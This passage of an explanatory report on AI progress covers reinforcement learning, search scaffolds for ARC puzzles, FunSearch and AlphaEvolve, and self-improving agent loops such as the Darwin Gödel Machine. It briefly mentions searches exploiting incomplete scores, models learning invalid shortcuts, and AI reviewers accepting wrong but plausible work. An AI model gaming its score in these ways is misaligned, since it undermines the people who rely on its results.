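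These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine smaller steps into a new method. They are weaker evidence that it lets models solve new kinds of problems, because the hard problems were difficult mainly because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the base models might have solved many of them one step at a time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way to help models with problems they never solve, using little finetuning data. They had each model attempt each training problem 256 times, selected 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, and finetuned it on a teacher model's solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning and repeated the whole procedure three times.

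Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions supplied outside information, so the result doesn't show that a model can cross this boundary unaided. But it suggests that a few dozen well-chosen problems with solutions can enable much more learning.

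### When an ability counts as present

Both sides rely on pass@k, which becomes harder to interpret as k grows. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing may also favour base models in these comparisons, because their answers tend to vary more than those of trained models.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six hard problems that they could judge clearly. Lucky guesses therefore seem too rare to explain the whole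 pattern, though these checks covered few problems. They are also less of a concern for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

Even a valid solution may be too rare to matter. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a correct proof of any length is "present" in the sense that the model could in principle write it. Li and Liu show why this sense is too weak in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026). When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result gives answer y a probability proportional to

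p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the odds in favour of the right one by exp(1/β). With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, that factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make even a one-in-a-billion answer almost certain.

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has written it, so in practice it cannot bring out an ability that the model almost never shows. Suppose a base model had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a training question on each attempt. The chance of even one success in 5.3 million attempts, the number R1-Zero made, would be about 0.5%. Calling such an ability "latent" would not help predict what training could bring out.

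Li and Liu therefore distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training, which they call its "accessible support". Elicitation makes behaviour within this range more reliable, and creation extends the range. By this standard, both reinforcement learning and finetuning on examples may do either. Reinforcement learning is elicitation if the model stays close to its base version and is rewarded only for answers it already sometimes writes. Finetuning on solutions from people, a search program or a stronger model can be creation.

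This definition is more useful, but it makes the answer depend on how many attempts the model gets. In Wang and colleagues' five-step problem, the model initially succeeds in 0.24% of its attempts. They treat the problem as effectively impossible for the model because 128 failures in a row would not rule out a success rate that low with 95% confidence. Yet the model would have a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 92% chance within 1,024. The same improvement would count as creating an ability if the model gets 100 attempts, and as eliciting one if it gets 1,000.

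Predictions of what reinforcement learning will achieve should be based on the number of attempts made during training. Before training, Gemma solved none of Qu's 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, so a tester would have concluded that the ability was missing. Training involved far more attempts, and Gemma learned to solve half of the problems.

### What each answer implies for AGI

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a language model already has, pretraining largely determines whether the model can become AGI. A base model that occasionally produces the necessary behaviour might need little further training, but no amount of reinforcement learning would be enough for one that never does. Before training, developers could estimate this limit by sampling the base model many times, at least on tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. Raising the limit would take better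 pretraining or training on solutions from people or stronger models, though the developer of the strongest model would have no stronger one to copy.

That limit may still be far above what models do on a single attempt. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69% of the new competition problems within 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. After 450 training steps, it solved only 28% on the first attempt. The gap between these two measures was more than 40 points for all six training algorithms they compared. Better elicitation could therefore more than double the first-attempt score without creating any new ability.

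If reinforcement learning can also create abilities, what the base model can do when sampled does not set a fixed limit on what it can learn. A developer could keep extending its abilities by training it on problems slightly too hard for it. Safety tests based on sampling would then underestimate what further training could produce. But the remaining work might still not be modest, because someone has to supply suitable problems and verifiers at each stage. The clearest evidence that models learn new methods also comes from experiments on artificial tasks with perfect verifiers.

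On long tasks, reinforcement learning may both bring out existing abilities and create new ones. If a task has 100 independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. Training would only have made familiar steps more reliable, but the model could now complete a task that was practically impossible for it before. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can sometimes correct a mistake, so the true improvement may be smaller or larger.

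How much more work AGI would take depends on what current models lack. If they mainly need to carry out longer sequences of things they already do fairly well, reinforcement learning could bring them much closer to AGI even if it never teaches a new step. If they need skills they almost never show, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and developers must first teach those skills another way.

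## Searching for programs that solve the task

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may need no further training if a program can collect thousands of attempts and recognise the right one. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried this with GPT-4o on puzzles that are easy for most people but were very hard for language models. He more than quadrupled the model's score without changing its weights.

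### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, used as an example in *HYSYNTH* (2024), each grey shape touches several coloured shapes and takes the colour of the one that is a single cell. Random guessing is impractical because a 30 × 30 grid can be filled with ten colours in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways.

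This first collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, and smaller hidden sets. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in the test. The entries in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by trying enormous numbers of simple programs, without any language model.

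ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in each puzzle to make such brute force less effective. In one puzzle, the solver must cut out a framed area of the grid, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, taking 2.7 minutes on average. In May 2025, the best AI system scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as noise.

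### Greenblatt's experiment

Greenblatt had GPT-4o write Python programs that would turn each first grid into the second, rather than asking it for the answer grid, because a computer can run such a program on the examples to check whether it works. Melanie Mitchell's *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* describes the procedure. The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long, as much text as a 50-page thesis. It showed every grid as an image and in several text formats, listed the differences between grids, and included handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning about other puzzles. GPT-4o then reasoned about the rule and wrote a program, repeating this about 5,000 times per puzzle.

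The method next picked the 12 most promising programs and showed GPT-4o where each one's output differed from the correct grid. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revised programs. From those that reproduced all the examples, the method kept the three most common answers for the new grid.

The grey-shapes puzzle shows why revision can help. *HYSYNTH* sampled ten programs from GPT-4o in a small language made for such puzzles, and six were the same almost correct program. It gave each grey shape the colour of a neighbour without requiring that neighbour to be a single cell, and adding that one condition would have fixed it.

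Greenblatt and a colleague first compared his result on the public puzzles with a record of 34% on the hidden ones, which are harder. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives later scores on both.

| Puzzles | GPT-4o alone | Greenblatt's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training puzzles, his own test | not reported | 71% |
| 100 public evaluation puzzles, his own test | not reported | about 50% |
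| Public evaluation puzzles, ARC Prize's leaderboard | 9% | 42% |
| Semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize's leaderboard | 5% | 43% |

The leaderboard run used 2,048 programs per puzzle, about a quarter as many as the original, which may explain most of the drop from 50% to 42%. Greenblatt's 50% figure also has a standard error of five percentage points.

By some measures, this was a modest addition. It needed no training and took one researcher about a week, much of it spent on the prompt and on ways of showing the grids to the model. But Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, put the running cost at around $400 per puzzle, though a person can often solve one at a glance.

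### The arithmetic of search

If each program is right with probability p, the pass@k formula gives the number of programs needed for a 95% chance that at least one is right:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If one program in 1,000 is right, a search needs about 3,000 programs per puzzle. At Greenblatt's rough cost of five cents each, that is $150. If only one in a million is right, the search needs three million programs and costs $150,000, and at one in a billion it costs $150 million. So search can make up for an unreliable model, but it can't do much if the model almost never writes a correct program.

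Greenblatt's scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that his method would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to reach the test's 85% target. Going from 2,048 to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, which implies that each doubling adds about 2.7 points and each tenfold increase adds about nine. One explanation is that the puzzles vary greatly in how hard they are for the model. If about 9% of them have a p between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, another 9% have one between 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, and so on, every tenfold increase in sampling will add about 9% of the puzzles to those solved. Each further point therefore costs more than the last. At five cents a program, 100 million programs would cost $5 million per puzzle.

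All of this requires a way to pick out the right program. Suppose a search produces 3,000 programs, three of them right, and nobody can check them. A random choice then succeeds one time in 1,000, the same as if the model had made a single attempt. An imperfect check that wrongly accepts 1% of the bad programs would still let through about 30 of them along with the three good ones. Voting for the most common answer may still find the right one, because wrong programs tend to fail in different ways, but it will fail if many of them share a mistake. ARC's examples are an imperfect check, because a program can reproduce all of them with a rule that gives the wrong answer on the new grid.

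### Two readings of the result

In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) treat Greenblatt's curve as typical of brute force. Chollet describes a language model as a store of small memorised programs. A prompt retrieves one that fits, and if none does, the model fails, however simple the problem. His example is a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, which models could decode only for shifts that are common online. He thinks models can't put together a new program for a new situation. A computer can do that by searching through combinations of basic operations, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as programs get longer. Chollet therefore wants a neural network to guide the search, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose which few moves to calculate.

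Greenblatt's method is close to that recipe, with GPT-4o supplying the intuition, so Chollet could cite its success as support for his view. But he and Knoop deny that scaling it up would give AGI. People consider a handful of possible rules and check them mentally, whereas the method writes thousands of programs. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as a human does, so needing thousands of guesses counts against the method. Mitchell doubts that the method does any abstraction, and points out that better abstraction reduces the need for search.

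Greenblatt gave the model more of the credit. He argued that his scaffold would not have worked without GPT-4o or a similar model, and that GPT-3 would have scored almost nothing because it could barely program. He also thinks that language models do learn while they process a prompt, even though their weights stay fixed. But he did not regard the result as much progress towards AGI. He warned that putting a lot of effort into eliciting a model's abilities could raise ARC scores in ways that might not carry over to more realistic tasks.

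Both sides agree that the model and the search were each necessary, so some of the dispute is over which contributed more. Part of it can also be tested. If models only retrieve what they have memorised, a better model should still need a huge search to solve new puzzles, whereas if models can adapt, a better one should need less searching.

### From thousands of programs to 29 candidates

By the winter of 2025–26, the search involved far fewer candidates. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with at most 29 candidates per puzzle. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. When ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026, the best commercial model on its leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%.

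Only 11 of the 29 candidates are programs. Another eight come from a model reasoning about the grids as text, and ten from a model given a picture of them. Land mixed the three types because they fail on different puzzles. Seven of the ten picture-based candidates solved a puzzle that involves magnifying a small region, but none of the programs did. Only programs solved another puzzle, which requires tracing an edge. If early candidates agree, the system stops without running the rest.

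Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates with their full reasoning and names a first and second choice, which earn two points and one point. The two grids with the most points become the system's two guesses. Majority voting would be simpler, but on hard puzzles the majority is often wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges included the correct candidate in their choices. With judges instead of majority voting, the system solved seven more of the 167 test grids in the public set.

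Choosing among candidates was still a serious weakness. The right answer was among the candidates for 144 of the 167 grids, or 86%, but the system solved only 128, or 77%. (It got one of these by combining parts of several wrong candidates.) In one failure, the examples show water flowing straight down, and the new grid adds walls that block it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers because nothing in the examples showed what walls do.

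Moghe and Chin found the opposite problem on the easier ARC-AGI-1, where the main limit was that the model often never produced the right idea. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off. Five agents describe the pattern in words and another agent writes several programs, which the scaffold tests on the examples. Choosing by these tests achieved about 95% of what perfect selection would have, so better selection could have added little. Removing the step that revised failed programs lowered the score by only 0.75 points, while letting the system abandon a failing idea and start the puzzle again raised it by 9.75. Land also found that repeated revision made his results worse, because it kept candidates close to the first idea. Revision can fix a nearly correct program, like the one in the grey-shapes puzzle, but it does little for a program based on the wrong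 rule.

### Whether models absorb the search

Nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Land had predicted that the gap between an elaborate system and the best single model would narrow as models improved.

The same thing had happened on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o scored 5% alone and 43% with Greenblatt's search. Less than a year later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53% at its medium setting, without an outside program to generate and test thousands of candidates. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle.

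Reinforcement learning is a plausible mechanism, since it can train a model to do in one attempt what once took many. Reasoning models can also search within a single reply by writing down a possible rule, testing it against the examples and trying another. So "absorbed" is only partly right, because some of the search has just moved from the scaffold into the model's reasoning, where it still costs money. A preview of Deep Think cost $77.16 a puzzle, twice as much as Land's system, and scored 45.1%. An early version of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle.

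Moghe and Chin's experiment suggests that the two kinds of search can partly replace each other. They ran every system with reasoning off. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 15.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one attempt, and their best scaffold raised this to 67.25% for $0.62 a puzzle, far more than Greenblatt achieved for several hundred dollars. The experiment doesn't show how much the scaffold would add to a model with reasoning on.

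Some of the improvement may be specific to ARC. According to Chollet, OpenAI had trained the early version of o3 on the public training puzzles, and developers have had years to prepare for this format. Hidden test puzzles prevent a model from memorising answers, but not from getting used to coloured grids. Still, the fall from thousands of programs to a few dozen candidates, and then to a single commercial system, favours Greenblatt's view that better models would need less help. Chollet can reply that reasoning models are no longer plain language models, and that he and his colleagues already counted search through chains of reasoning as a form of adaptation. That distinction matters less for the amount of work left before AGI than whether developers' ordinary training can replace last year's scaffold. If it can, nobody has to build a special search for each kind of task. ARC-AGI-3, the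 successor with interactive games, tests whether this holds when the format changes.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

An ARC program either reproduces the examples or it doesn't. Many problems have a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, which allows a much more efficient search. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and the model finds each one in 1,000 attempts on average. Without a graded score, it has to find all three in the same attempt, which takes about a billion attempts. If the score rises with each improvement, the search can keep each one and build on it, so it needs only about 3,000 attempts.

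In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, a person writes a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system shows a language model some of the better programs found so far and prompts it to write an improved version. It then runs the new program, stores it with its score unless it fails, and repeats the cycle.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three lie on a line. Each point has n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be. With eight coordinates there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, which form far too many collections to try them all. The largest known cap set in that case had 496 points, and FunSearch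 found one with 512.

The language model wrote a short function that gives each point a priority, instead of listing the points itself. Fixed code went through the points in order of priority, adding each one that didn't complete a line, and the score was the size of the resulting set. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer can check the record by going through the 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set. Because checking is this easy, the model's proposals could be wrong nearly all the time without doing any harm.

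AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, extends the loop from one short function to whole programs. It uses stronger models and needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and scores each program, and only correct programs with high scores go back into its database. To keep one early success from crowding out other programs, it can maintain several separate populations or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

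Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. It did so by improving a program that searches for such procedures, which scored higher when it found one with fewer multiplications. Ordinary algebra can confirm that the procedure is right. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because a large matrix can be divided repeatedly into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and the saving applies at each level. For matrices of size 1,024, there are five levels, and the number of multiplications falls by 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10%.

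Both results show that a language model can contribute to new discoveries, though neither shows general intelligence. They complicate the idea that search only elicits what a model already has, because the model supplied the individual changes but would probably never have written the final program in one attempt. By Li and Liu's standard, whether the discovery counts as elicitation or creation depends on whether the budget includes the search.

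The method has since spread well beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system updated in March 2026, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and gets good results at low cost with open-weight models. Because the comparison uses Google's reported scores, the two systems may not have had equal budgets. In *Nature*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google described what is probably the most important successor of 2026, a system that uses tree search and a language model to write scientific software. Its programs for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions outperformed the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Other researchers have applied the loop to scientific data processing, in *CVEvolve* (2026), to code that computes on encrypted data, and to an agent's own code.

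### Work without an automatic score

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) mentions AlphaEvolve's use in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and speeding up code for matrix multiplication. These successes all involve results that a computer can measure, usually within minutes or hours. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user normally provides the evaluator, so people still decide what counts as good.

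Working out what to score can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would guide the system towards valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the results. The search favors programs that score higher, so anything missing from the score is likely to be missing from the solution. For instance, a scheduling program scored only on how fully it uses machines might put off an urgent job forever.

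Code search can still be used on tasks that have no ready-made score, because people can often build one. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but a forecasting program can be tested on past years. An engineer can score a bridge design by simulating loads on it. The search is only as good as the simulation or historical record, and a wrong simulation will lead it to designs that work only in that simulation.

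When no such substitute exists, the search needs a judge. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 candidates would need 500 hours, which is usually longer than doing the job. Language models are faster, and Land's judges picked the right answer for 127 of the 144 grids that had a correct candidate. But those puzzles are much easier to judge than a business plan, because each has one correct answer and several worked examples. The judges also failed in the cases where the examples didn't settle the rule, and most professional work is less fully specified than a puzzle. The judge's errors matter more in a larger search, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a wrong answer that looks right. DeepSeek had the same problem when it trained a model against its helpfulness network.

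Some work also doesn't allow thousands of attempts. A program can fail 2,999 times on a copy of the data without doing much harm, but an agent negotiating a contract or treating a patient usually gets one try, and the result may take months to appear. The agent could search over imagined actions instead, as Gao's paperclip agent does, but then the model's own predictions become the score. An agent that met OpenAI's definition of AGI would have to do a lot of this kind of work, where extra sampling helps little and the model has to be right on nearly the first try.

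## Systems that improve themselves and AI research done by AI

Greenblatt's search did not change GPT-4o itself, so writing thousands of programs for one puzzle made the model no better at the next. Other researchers have built loops that keep what works in each round and use it to improve the system before the next. If such a loop kept going, turning a language model into AGI could take a lot of work but little human effort, because the models would do most of the work.

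### Finetuning on a model's own reasoning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind around GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion weights. They prompted it with ten worked examples, then had it reason through thousands of questions whose answers they already knew. A program kept only the reasoning that led to right answers, and they finetuned GPT-J on it. They then had the finetuned model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. Each finetuning run started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, so the improvement from round to round came from the training data.

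A question the model gets wrong adds nothing to this data, so the loop stops once the model can't solve any new questions. (R1-Zero's training had the same problem when every answer in a group was wrong.) To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

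On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the few-shot prompt, 68.8% after the loop without hints, and 72.5% after the loop with hints. Finetuning the same model on answers alone gave 60.0%. With hints, the loop nearly doubled the few-shot score using ten worked examples and 9,741 questions with known answers. The result almost matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and finetuned on answers.

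The loop helped much less with mathematics. GPT-J's score on GSM8K rose from 3.1% to 10.7% after 36 rounds without hints and another ten with them. By then, its training data covered only 28.7% of the available problems, because the model could not solve the others and hints rarely helped. PaLM, a much larger base model, had reached 56.9% on the same test with chain-of-thought prompting alone. Using a better base model helped far more than dozens of rounds of self-improvement on a weak one. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the loop failed to start even on simple addition.

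Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning into the training data. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more solutions by making the model's output more random, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the finetuned models got worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues later found that their model learned invalid shortcuts from its own successful answers.

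### Training data that a model writes for itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which teaches a model to write its own study material, whereas STaR teaches a model to answer questions. SEAL has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a short factual passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A program finetunes the model on the passage and these statements, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program finds which list for each passage leads to the most accurate answers. The program then finetunes the model to write lists like the best ones. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO first, but the training was unstable, so they used this simpler method, which resembles STaR's.

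The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about the passages after different kinds of finetuning.

| Finetuning data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
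| Passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage at a time, the final score was 13.5 points higher than after training on the passage alone. Simply having the model write statements added 6.2 points, and the outer loop, the part that improves with practice, added the other 7.3. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. Still, the trained model's statements worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, so the trained model did not need a stronger teacher for this task.

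The model overtook GPT-4.1 after two rounds of the outer loop, but later rounds added little. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that it had already settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. Checking a mathematics answer is almost instant, but each reward here takes 30 to 45 seconds because the program has to finetune and test a model to judge each list. The 250 lists in a round would therefore take two to three hours if run one after another.

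In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to finetune itself on the example grids of an ARC puzzle. It picked from options that people had written, such as adding rotated or flipped copies of the grids or changing the number of passes through them. Its choices led to a correct solution 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% of the time afterwards. But the test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the second figure represents 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and settings designed by people solved all of them.

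*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a system could in principle write arbitrary code to change itself, including its scaffold, but that the number of options makes such changes hard to build and test. SEAL therefore lets the model choose only training data and training settings. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues propose having the model write these questions too, which would let the method use text that has no prepared questions, but the model would then be writing the questions used to test it.

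### A scaffold that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes the scaffold around the language model but not the model's weights.

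It starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a command line and a tool for viewing and editing files. The loop then works as follows:

1. A program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
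4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Because the tasks and the self-modification both involve programming, an agent that gets better at the tasks should also get better at improving itself.

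After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot coding test. The Polyglot result is more reliable because most of the test's tasks were not used to select the agents. On the 50 tasks that were, the score rose from 14% to 38%, so nearly a third of that gain did not carry over to the full test. The SWE-bench result may be inflated for the same reason.

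The changes that helped were ordinary software engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace text without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. These changes also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

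One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model use, which is cheap compared with pretraining, and no researcher had to design each feature. But hand-built scaffolds had already scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system roughly matched the human engineers' results, using a model that could already write code.

Two comparisons show that both self-modification and the archive mattered. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so better agents never modified themselves. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the program kept only the latest agent, and a single bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoids this problem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a program that always kept the highest scorer might have discarded them.

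Zhang and colleagues recognise that the frozen language model limits what the system can achieve. They suggest that a future version could rewrite the code that trains the model, but this would take far more computing power.

### Successors in 2026

Several later systems change parts of the loop that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the success of its descendants as well as its own. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which creates and changes its own tools while working on a task.

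*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit its own improvement procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on handwritten instructions for deciding what to improve, and these instructions assume that the task is coding. When the researchers applied it to predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, it scored 0%. Rewriting the instructions by hand raised this to 59%. The new system, which could rewrite its own instructions, reached 71%, although the difference from the hand-rewritten version was not statistically significant. All the systems started at zero because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. Some of the gain therefore came from learning the format, and the starting score is weak evidence of the model's judgement.

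In a further test, more relevant to self-improvement, the researchers used systems that had practised on paper review and robotics to improve agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The practised systems produced much better graders within 50 rounds, while the original procedure produced little or no improvement. The practised systems had acquired useful methods, such as keeping a memory of past changes and tracking performance. This is evidence that a system can get better at making improvements in general. Zhang and colleagues caution that it does not establish self-accelerating improvement, because the language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed.

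*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the strongest successor so far, and it also changes the scoring. It evolves coding agents together with agents that review their code. For a fixed period, a single reviewer grades every coder's work while new reviewers compete to replace it. A challenger takes over only if it does better on a set of code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old reviewer, so it never mixes two standards. It also rewards new reviewers for rejecting AI-generated work that the old reviewer had accepted, which discourages excessive leniency.

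They tested the system with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks. The search ran the coding agents only at Astra's low reasoning setting, so the other rows in the table show how well the resulting scaffolds transferred.

| Reasoning setting | Simple scaffold | Evolved with fixed scoring | Evolved with changing reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
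| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At the low setting, the new scaffold added 13.3 points, about as much as switching the simple scaffold from low to high. At the high setting, it added only 2.7 points, and the scaffold evolved with fixed scoring did slightly worse than the simple one. So the evolved scaffolds partly replaced reasoning the model could do by itself, as with Moghe and Chin's scaffold for ARC.

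Reviewers that change also let the loop work on tasks without an automatic score. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved system's papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline's. This is weak evidence that the papers contained better science, because the reviewers were language models. People no longer have to score every paper, but the method still relies on human judgement because it tests its reviewers against people's past decisions.

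### Why a loop stalls or keeps going

Whether a loop stalls depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If the first round improves a system by g and each later round adds r times as much as the one before, the total is

g + gr + gr² + gr³ + … = g / (1 − r), when r is less than 1.

Suppose the first improvement is 10% of the starting level and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and their total never exceeds 20%. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 100%. If r is 1, every round adds another 10%, so the total reaches 100% after ten rounds and keeps rising without limit. If r is 1.1, the twentieth round alone adds about 61%. A small change in r near 1 therefore makes an enormous difference to the eventual total, but early results look almost the same. After three rounds, the totals for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are about 27%, 30%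 and 33%.

The value of r depends on how much an improvement helps the system find the next one and how much harder the next one is to find. Suppose each round makes a coding agent 20% more productive at improving itself, but the next improvement of the same size takes 50% more work. The agent then achieves 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 times as much as it did in the same amount of time in the previous round. Its total progress levels off at five times the first gain, even though it keeps getting better at improving itself.

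In real systems, r is not constant, and it usually falls as the easy improvements run out. Progress in STaR, SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine slowed because of something each loop could not change. STaR ran out of problems that its model could solve. SEAL's model soon found a good style for its statements, and better wording could not help much more. The Darwin Gödel Machine could change any part of its scaffold, but not the model inside it.

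Changing that part can restart the improvement. On DeepSWE, the search with fixed scoring stopped finding better agents, while the search with changing reviewers continued to improve. Scores can also level off near the top of a test while the underlying ability keeps growing, because they can't exceed 100%.

AI companies can change the base model itself, as well as the training data, reinforcement learning, scaffolds and tests, so they aren't limited by a frozen model. Their own models increasingly help with all of this work. The remaining questions are how much of it the models can do and whether their help speeds up development of the next model.

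### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

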